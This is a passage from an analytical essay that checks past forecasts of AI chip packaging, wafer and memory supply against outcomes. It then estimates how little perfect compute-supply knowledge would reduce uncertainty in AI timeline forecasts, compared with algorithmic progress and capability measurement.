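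| Compute production | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

The judgement about packaging was nearly right, and most of the error came from converting packaging wafers to compute. If that conversion is off by about 15–20% a year, the forecast is off by more than a third after two years, even if the forecaster knows the exact number of wafers.

The efficiency factor looks reasonable. Dean's figures give Nvidia's B200 2.5 times the performance of an H100 from about twice the chip area, or 1.25 times the performance per unit of area. The forecast assumed 1.22 for the average chip in 2025. That may be slightly high, because older and weaker chips were still selling.

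The remaining explanation for the error is chip production. Dividing 13 million H100-equivalents by 1.22 gives the area of about 11 million H100-sized chips, compared with a forecast of 9 million. Total chip area therefore roughly doubled from the 2024 level of 5.5 million H100-sized chips, instead of growing 1.65-fold as forecast. If the average chip was less than 1.22 times as efficient as an H100 for its area, production grew even more. Either way, there is no sign of the 1.2-fold penalty for harder packaging.

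These figures are rough. If year-end capacity in 2026 was only 100,000, packaging capacity grew 1.6-fold that year and compute per wafer grew by about the same amount, which would make the conversion from wafers to compute even harder to predict.

Memory is harder to check because Epoch AI measures HBM supply in dollars. The market grew from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. This fits Dean's assumption that raw HBM output would double, if the average price per bit stayed about the same.

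The forecast was much more accurate because it did not fully trust TSMC's published expansion plan. With 1.6-fold growth in packaging and everything else unchanged, it would have predicted that compute production would grow only 1.8-fold a year, reaching about 16 million H100-equivalents in 2026, half the provisional outcome.

### The judgement that wafers would not run short

Dean thought wafers were very unlikely to limit AI chip production over the next three years. AI had used at most 3% of TSMC's combined N5 and N3 output in 2023, and there were reports of those lines running as low as 70% full. Even if AI chip production doubled every year, AI's share would not pass about 40% by 2027. (Doubling 3% four times actually gives 48%, or about 27% if total capacity also grows by 15% a year.)

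The projected share was accurate for 2025. Doubling 3% twice gives 12%, and Epoch's estimates for that year are 10–12% of a very similar total. But N3 wafers ran short in 2026, as AI chips moved to that process at the same time.

Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3 wafers in 2026. The 40% limit applies to 3- and 5-nanometre wafers combined, so this estimate doesn't mean that the limit failed a year early. N3 made up about 41% of the world's combined total in late 2025. If that share held in 2026, 60% of N3 would be about a quarter of the total. AI chips on the 5-nanometre process would add to this, but AI's share would probably still be below 40%.

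The mistake was to assume that AI companies could use any wafer in the combined total. A designer can't move an N3 chip to a half-empty 5-nanometre line without redesigning it, so spare capacity on one process doesn't prevent a shortage on the other.

Dean expected wafers to become the limit after 2027, slowing growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. Wafers ran short sooner, but this hardly made the forecast's numbers less accurate, because production in 2026 seems to have already reached a level that the forecast did not expect until later.

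### A scenario from 2024

The consulting firm Bain (2024) said that if data centres' demand for current-generation GPUs doubled by 2026, makers of CoWoS components would need to almost triple their capacity. Bain called the doubling a reasonable assumption but did not clearly give a starting year.

The accuracy of the forecast that capacity would almost triple depends on the starting date. Almost tripling from the end of 2024 means about 110,000 wafers a month, within a factor of 1.2 of the provisional outcome, while starting from the end of 2023 gives about 43,000, a third of the outcome.

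Even on the favourable reading, the forecast is right only because two errors cancel. Bain assumed demand would double, but production measured in equivalents of the H100, the current-generation GPU in 2024, rose more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026. Bain also expected packaging to grow faster than GPU supply, but compute grew much faster than packaging. The scenario was useful for identifying packaging and memory as the likely shortages, but of little use for estimating how much compute would exist.

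### Error by time ahead

Forecasts of CoWoS capacity were accurate to within a factor of 1.3 up to about 16 months ahead. All seven forecasts made 12 to 16 months ahead were within that factor of what was built, counting Morgan Stanley and MoneyDJ separately. Their median error was a factor of 1.1, and five of them were within a factor of 1.25. None of the three forecasts made 18 to 24 months ahead was within a factor of 1.3. The 16-month horizon is somewhat longer than the six to nine months that outsiders' limited view of tool orders would suggest.

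For total compute, Dean's forecast was still at about 1.3 after 20 months. This may be because errors in different inputs partly cancelled over the longer horizon, or because Dean did unusually well, and one forecast isn't enough to tell which.

The seven packaging forecasts are much weaker evidence than seven independent tests. They cover only three year-ends at one company, and several of the forecasters probably spoke to the same suppliers. A method that worked only half the time would get all three year-ends right one time in eight. The easiest forecasts to find may also be better than average, because news sites tend to repeat figures from banks and publications with good sources.

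All of these forecasts also come from one long boom, and nearly every large error was on the low side. Raising two-year estimates by about 40% would have helped for 2024 and probably for 2026. The same correction would have made TSMC's January 2022 spending budget a much worse overestimate, since the company cut that budget nine months later.

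## What supply forecasts add to AI timeline forecasts

The best public forecast of the world's AI compute was still within a factor of about 1.3 after 20 months. An AI timeline forecast, which predicts when AI will reach a stated level of capability, also has to estimate how much of that compute the leading company will have, what the company will do with it and how good its methods will be. Specialists in chips and power know a lot about total compute but much less about these other factors.

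### From world supply to one company's model

A simple version of the chain from supply to capability multiplies four quantities:

$$C = K \times s \times u \times A$$

$K$ is the world's stock of AI compute, $s$ is the leading company's share of it, and $u$ is the fraction of that share the company uses to train its main model. $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much each operation achieves compared with today's methods. The result, $C$, is the effective compute used to train the model, assuming all training runs last equally long.

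Dean expected the world stock to grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027 and the leading company's share to grow 1.5-fold a year. The leading company's stock would then grow about 3.4-fold a year, or roughly 40-fold over three years. A third of the doublings would come from the rising share, so even a perfect forecast of world supply would not predict them.

A leading company's share of the world's AI compute is hard to estimate from chip sales because many AI companies rent their chips. Dean used OpenAI as the example and estimated from reports of its costs that it was renting the equivalent of about 460,000 H100s at the end of 2024, or about 5% of the world stock. Dean expected that share to reach 20% by the end of 2027. Google and Meta owned more compute, but Dean assumed they used only about 30% of it to develop advanced AI, since much of the rest ran their recommendation systems.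 A 20% share growing 1.5-fold a year would reach 100% in about four years, so the 3.4-fold rate has to end soon even if the fabs keep up.

A company can also change how it uses its chips without buying more. In Dean's projection for 2027, the leading company spends about 35% of its compute on experiments, 20% on generating training data, and around 20% each on training runs and serving users. Most of the remainder runs AI systems that do research. Dean warns that these figures depend much more on the AI 2027 scenario than the supply forecast does.

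Epoch AI expects that companies could keep increasing their training compute 5-fold a year for another year or two by using a larger share of their total compute for training. OpenAI's total compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, so the share used for training would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year to keep up that pace. If the share started at a hypothetical 10%, it would be 23% after one year, 52% after two and an impossible 117% after three.

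Compute that serves users can raise capability too, because a model often does better with more computing time per answer. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, treats 10 to 100 times more computing per answer as a substitute for about 10 times more training. This works only up to a point, because some tasks are too hard for the trained model no matter how much computing time it gets.

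Studies that *GATE* cites found that the computing needed to train a model to a given performance halved every 9 to 16 months, so algorithmic efficiency grew 1.7- to 2.5-fold a year. Companies can also use better software on every chip they already own, while better chips must first be made, packaged and installed in a data centre. A breakthrough in training methods can therefore change what AI can do long before any new chip plant could.

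### How much a perfect supply forecast would remove

Suppose a forecaster gives each of the four quantities an error factor two years ahead, all at the same level of confidence. If the errors are independent, the error factor $f$ for effective compute is:

$$\ln f = \sqrt{(\ln f_K)^2 + (\ln f_s)^2 + (\ln f_u)^2 + (\ln f_A)^2}$$

A factor of 1.4 for world supply is slightly worse than Dean's result after 20 months. The leading company's share might stay the same or grow 1.5-fold a year, so in two years it could be 1 to 2.25 times today's, a factor of 1.5 either side of the middle. The fraction of compute that goes to training is mostly a guess, but a range of 15% to 35% also gives a factor of about 1.5. For efficiency, the two halving times imply growth of 2.8- to 6.3-fold over two years, which is again a factor of about 1.5 either side.

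These older studies may understate current progress. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, wrote the assessment with access to Anthropic's internal data. If algorithmic efficiency now grows twice as fast as the highest older estimate, it will rise about 40-fold in two years. A forecaster who allows for a rise of 2.8-fold to 40-fold has an error factor of about 3.8.

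| Quantity, two years ahead | Error factor | Part of total uncertainty, older efficiency estimates | Part of total uncertainty, allowing for faster progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock of compute | 1.4 | 19% | 5% |
| Leading company's share | 1.5 | 27% | 7% |
| Fraction used for training | 1.5 | 27% | 7% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.5 or 3.8 | 27% | 80% |

The percentages are shares of the squared logarithmic error. With the older efficiency estimates, knowing world supply perfectly would cut the overall error factor from about 2.2 to 2.0. With the wider efficiency range, it would cut the factor only from 4.4 to 4.3.

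Errors in supply forecasts also have little effect on dates. If the leading company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year and efficiency about doubles each year, effective compute grows around 7-fold a year. At that rate, getting world supply wrong by a factor of 1.4 shifts the forecast date for reaching any given level of effective compute by about two months.

A timeline forecast also depends on how much compute human-level AI requires, which nobody knows. *GATE* cites a median estimate that training AI as capable as people would take $10^{36}$ operations, and another estimate that a person's brain performs only about $10^{24}$ in 30 years. If the required compute is uncertain by even a factor of ten either way, that uncertainty alone moves the date by 14 months in each direction, and perfect knowledge of supply removes only about 2% of the total uncertainty.

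The errors are not fully independent, though. Some new methods help only in large training runs, so more compute also raises efficiency. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and 4-fold in one 100,000 times larger. In that example, 40% more compute would raise the technique's benefit by only about 4%. Researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to new methods, and this link could be much stronger.

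Errors in forecasts of world chip supply and of the leading AI company's share of it may partly cancel. When chips are scarce, the richest AI companies can outbid everyone else, so a shortfall in world supply might hardly reduce the leader's compute. World supply would then be an even weaker guide to the leader's progress.

### Do bigger projects slow growth?

There are three supply-chain arguments for a stronger prediction, that compute growth will slow, delaying advanced AI. In September 2025 Epoch AI argued that lead times lengthen as spending rises. A company that spends less than $30 million can rent chips almost at once, but one that spends $3 billion needs a new data centre, and at around $300 billion the industry needs new fabs. Epoch's best guess was that each tenfold rise in compute adds about a year of lead time.

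Epoch expects longer lead times to slow growth in compute, because investors will check the returns on each step before paying for the next. OpenAI had over $15 billion of compute, and at 2.2-fold growth a year it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch expects longer lead times to delay that to around 2035.

A five-year delay seems large for a rise from $15 billion to $1 trillion, which is less than two tenfold steps, and it makes sense only if the extra waits accumulate. If each 2.2-fold step used to take a year and each now takes 0.34 years longer than the one before, the first five steps take 1.34, 1.68, 2.03, 2.37 and 2.71 years, or about ten years in total instead of five. If companies overlap the steps, the delay is closer to two years. It is also under two years if each tenfold rise adds only four months, which Epoch considered plausible.

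So far companies have overlapped these steps a great deal. Google paid turbine deposits and TSMC raised its budget, both committing money for 2028 and 2029 before anyone could know what 2026's chips would earn. World sales of AI compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, with only weak signs of a slowdown. This growth isn't a clean test of Epoch's argument, because the argument was about a single company's spending and the step-by-step calculation would have lowered the growth rate only from 2.2-fold to about 1.8-fold in the first year.

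Epoch was right that large projects run into inputs that take longer to supply, as the shortage of N3 wafers showed. But it seems to have overestimated how long investors would wait between steps. Epoch had listed this as a possible weakness, along with the chance that builders would shorten lead times, as xAI did with Colossus.

### If spending levels off after 2028

Some forecasters expect the slowdown to come from a lack of money. The compute in the largest training systems has been growing about 3.5-fold a year, mostly because companies keep spending more on them. A system built in 2028 might cost $140 billion, and few companies could keep multiplying their spending from there. If spending stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as computing per dollar improves, which is roughly 1.4-fold a year. A 2,000-fold increase in training compute takes about six years at the faster rate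 and over 22 years at the slower one.

Falling prices would partly offset this. In a slump, chip designers could not keep charging several times what their chips cost to make. If 60% of the cost of a training system is profit that competition could remove, removing it would give a one-time 2.5-fold increase in compute per dollar, equal to almost three years of growth at the slower rate.

Dean's forecast implies a similar slowdown from the supply side. If wafer shortages limit growth in chip production to 1.25-fold a year and chips keep improving at their previous rate, compute grows 1.7-fold a year. Both estimates imply that growth of over 3-fold a year is temporary, but they are not independent, since fabs expand faster when customers have more money.

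Compute growth up to 2026 can't confirm or refute a slowdown expected after 2028. Tool orders will provide earlier evidence, because chipmakers would cut them a year or two before the supply of compute slowed. In late 2026, chipmakers were still increasing their orders.

Continued improvement in algorithms would offset part of the delay to AI from such a slowdown. With algorithmic efficiency doubling each year, effective compute now rises tenfold in about 14 months. If the leading company's physical compute grew only 1.4- to 1.7-fold a year, the same rise would take 22 to 26 months. The delay would be longer if researchers ran short of compute for experiments.

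*GATE* models supply limits as adjustment costs, which make compute more expensive the faster the economy adds it. By default, these costs rise with the fourth power of the investment rate, so doubling that rate multiplies them by 16. This constraint is more gradual than a fixed lead time, because a planner can always get more compute sooner by paying enough.

In the simplest model with a two-year adjustment time, the stock of AI compute closes 39% of the gap between the compute buyers have and the compute they want in the first year, and 63% within two years. The world's stock tripled during 2025, so under this rule buyers must have wanted about six times the existing stock at the start of the year. That is high but not absurd, given the shortages. A long adjustment time is therefore compatible with very fast growth if demand is far enough ahead of supply.

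Even with adjustment costs, *GATE* puts the optimal immediate investment in AI at $25 trillion, according to Epoch AI, which itself calls the figure dubious. The figure is high partly because the basic version assumes the planner knows what AI will be able to do. Investment is slower in an optional version with uncertain returns, so the result depends at least as much on investors' confidence as on construction.

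### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements that complicate predictions of AI capability from compute supply. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word or part of a word that actually came next, so a lower value means better prediction.

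In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on a sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At those rates, it fell by around 0.07 in the roughly three years before February 2026 and would have fallen by about 0.12 in the nine months after.

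World compute grew about 3-fold a year throughout the slow period, when loss barely fell. A perfect supply forecast made in 2022 would have predicted the growth in compute, but not the slow period or the sudden fall in loss. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) wants to see the same results plotted against training compute. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

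Compute may still have made the acceleration possible. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once to compute it had not been able to use. If so, chips limited what OpenAI could train, but when it reached that limit depended on solving a research problem.

The loss figures also miss much of the improvement from training after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores on this measure, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training, especially reinforcement learning, which teaches models to reason by rewarding good results. For example, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that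 GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a broad capability index.

Two such indices, ECI and MCI, did not start rising faster when OpenAI's loss began falling faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. So the seven-fold change does not mean that AI as a whole began to improve seven times faster.

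Measures of what models can do still show very fast progress. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that it doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

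This is evidence against one prediction based on compute limits. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* described a scenario in which the doubling time would return to seven months by the end of the year. The idea was that companies had been rapidly increasing the share of compute they used for reinforcement learning, and that gains would slow once that share could not rise much further. By November there was no sign of a slowdown, though it could still come in 2027.

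AI progress also sped up without a matching acceleration in world compute supply. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, which it attributed to models trained to reason. METR thinks AI's own help with research explains most of the more recent speed-up at Anthropic. The blogger nostalgebraist, in a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), suspects instead that Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did. Supply specialists have no special advantage in judging these explanations.

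It is unclear how much compute will limit AI's help with research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that additional research labour from AI had already roughly doubled the pace of research without running into a compute bottleneck. This is evidence against the view that such labour is nearly useless without more chips. But Davidson thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later. If it does, supply forecasts would be much more useful.

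There is also a large dispute about what the measurements mean outside tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 33 equals about 18 months of growth. Disagreement over how to measure capability therefore shifts a timeline far more than a normal error in forecasting world supply does.

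### Dates inside and outside the predictable period

Compute supply is almost known for dates within the next year or two. Two forecasters who disagree about whether AI will automate most research by the end of 2027 can use the same supply figure, so they probably shouldn't spend much time on chip production. Their disagreement is about algorithms, how much compute the task needs, or how the leading companies will use the compute they have.

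Supply forecasts can still rule out some early dates, because a timeline that needs ten times more chips than the fabs can make is wrong. Suppose a forecaster thinks a capability needs 100 times the effective compute of today's best model. If effective compute grows 7-fold a year, the capability arrives in about 2.4 years. If a specialist shows that the world's stock of compute can grow only 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.25-fold, it arrives roughly four months later.

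For later dates, supply depends on how much companies want to build, which depends on how useful AI becomes. *GATE* includes this loop, in which more capable AI automates more work, the extra output pays for more investment, and the investment buys more compute. A compute forecast for 2034 therefore depends on a view about AI progress and isn't independent evidence for that view.

If annual production of AI compute is known for the next two years and then grows either 1.4-fold or 2.5-fold a year, production in the faster case is 32 times higher after six more years. Whether growth stays near 2.5-fold depends largely on whether AI revenue stays high enough to pay for it.

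If growth in effective compute slows from 7-fold to about 2.9-fold a year, and the level that AI needs is equally likely to be at any order of magnitude within reach, the chance of reaching that level in any given year falls by almost half. A forecaster who expects such a slowdown should put more probability on the next few years and on the distant future, and less on the years in between.

Government subsidies for chip production may do little to influence who leads in AI, whether AI timelines are short or long. If AI transforms the economy within about two years, it will do so on chips from existing fabs, and a subsidy for a new fab will come too late. If the change takes decades, access to AI will spread, and countries that use it well may gain more than the ones that make the chips.

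That argument is weakest for dates three to ten years away, when a fab that a government supports today could be making many of the chips in use. It also applies much less to export controls, which can redirect chips that companies have already made. Within about two years, a new rule might therefore affect which models a country can train. Controls on chipmaking tools take longer, perhaps five years, because they limit what future fabs can produce.

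### Hardware and machine learning expertise

Chipmakers and paid analysts see more of companies' commitments than outsiders do, but outsiders can get much of this knowledge from published estimates. A machine learning researcher can copy an estimate of world compute in a few minutes without understanding how CoWoS works. Dean's forecast, which used only public information, was accurate enough for most AI timeline forecasts. If private data cut the two-year error in world supply from a factor of 1.4 to 1.2, the error in effective compute would fall from a factor of about 2.2 to 2.1, using the older efficiency estimates.

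Learning about a fab's tool order a month before everyone else adds almost nothing to a forecast of whether AI will automate research in 2028 or 2032. Such private information is more useful to investors, who can profit from it, and to companies that need chips, which can reserve them early.

Researchers at the leading companies know how much compute their employer gives to training, whether a large run has failed and how much compute a new method saves. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so a company can have some idea of a model's abilities before outsiders know it exists. Few suppliers or regulators need to know these things, so less leaks about them than about fabs and power plants.

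Companies also have strong reasons to keep information about their AI development secret. Anthropic said that most of the evidence METR found most informative could speed up other developers, and removed it from the published assessment. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures would help competitors see where the company stood. A hardware specialist therefore can't use machine learning expertise as easily as a machine learning researcher can use supply estimates.

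AI progress is hard to predict even with the information. METR said that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret the evidence they had seen. Machine learning researchers also tend to know most about their own company and methods, and may know little about a rival's breakthrough.

The best way to compare the two kinds of expertise would be to ask both groups the same dated questions about compute sales and AI capabilities, then score the answers. A fair test would also give everyone the same published supply estimates, to see whether hardware specialists still did better.

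The groups' track records on their own subjects give a rough idea of their accuracy. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance of it being between 15 and 40. By March, Cotra thought this was much too conservative because a new model had already reached about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR's figure of up to 27 hours in November suggests that the original forecast was quite good, although METR had switched to new and harder tasks by then.

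Cotra's range for the time horizon is a factor of about 1.6 either side of the middle, while a good supply forecast might be accurate to within a factor of 1.25 a year ahead. Because time horizons grow much faster than compute, the two forecasts are similarly precise when measured in time. At recent rates, the time horizon grows by a factor of 1.6 in about two and a half months, and annual compute sales grow by a factor of 1.25 in about three.

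A time horizon measures performance on tests, and AI's real effects on research or the economy are harder to predict. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on over 100 experts and on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, and concluded that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. Hardware specialists can help judge how likely an energy shortage is to cause a slowdown. People who can see how the leading companies do their research are better placed to judge whether AI will speed up its own development.
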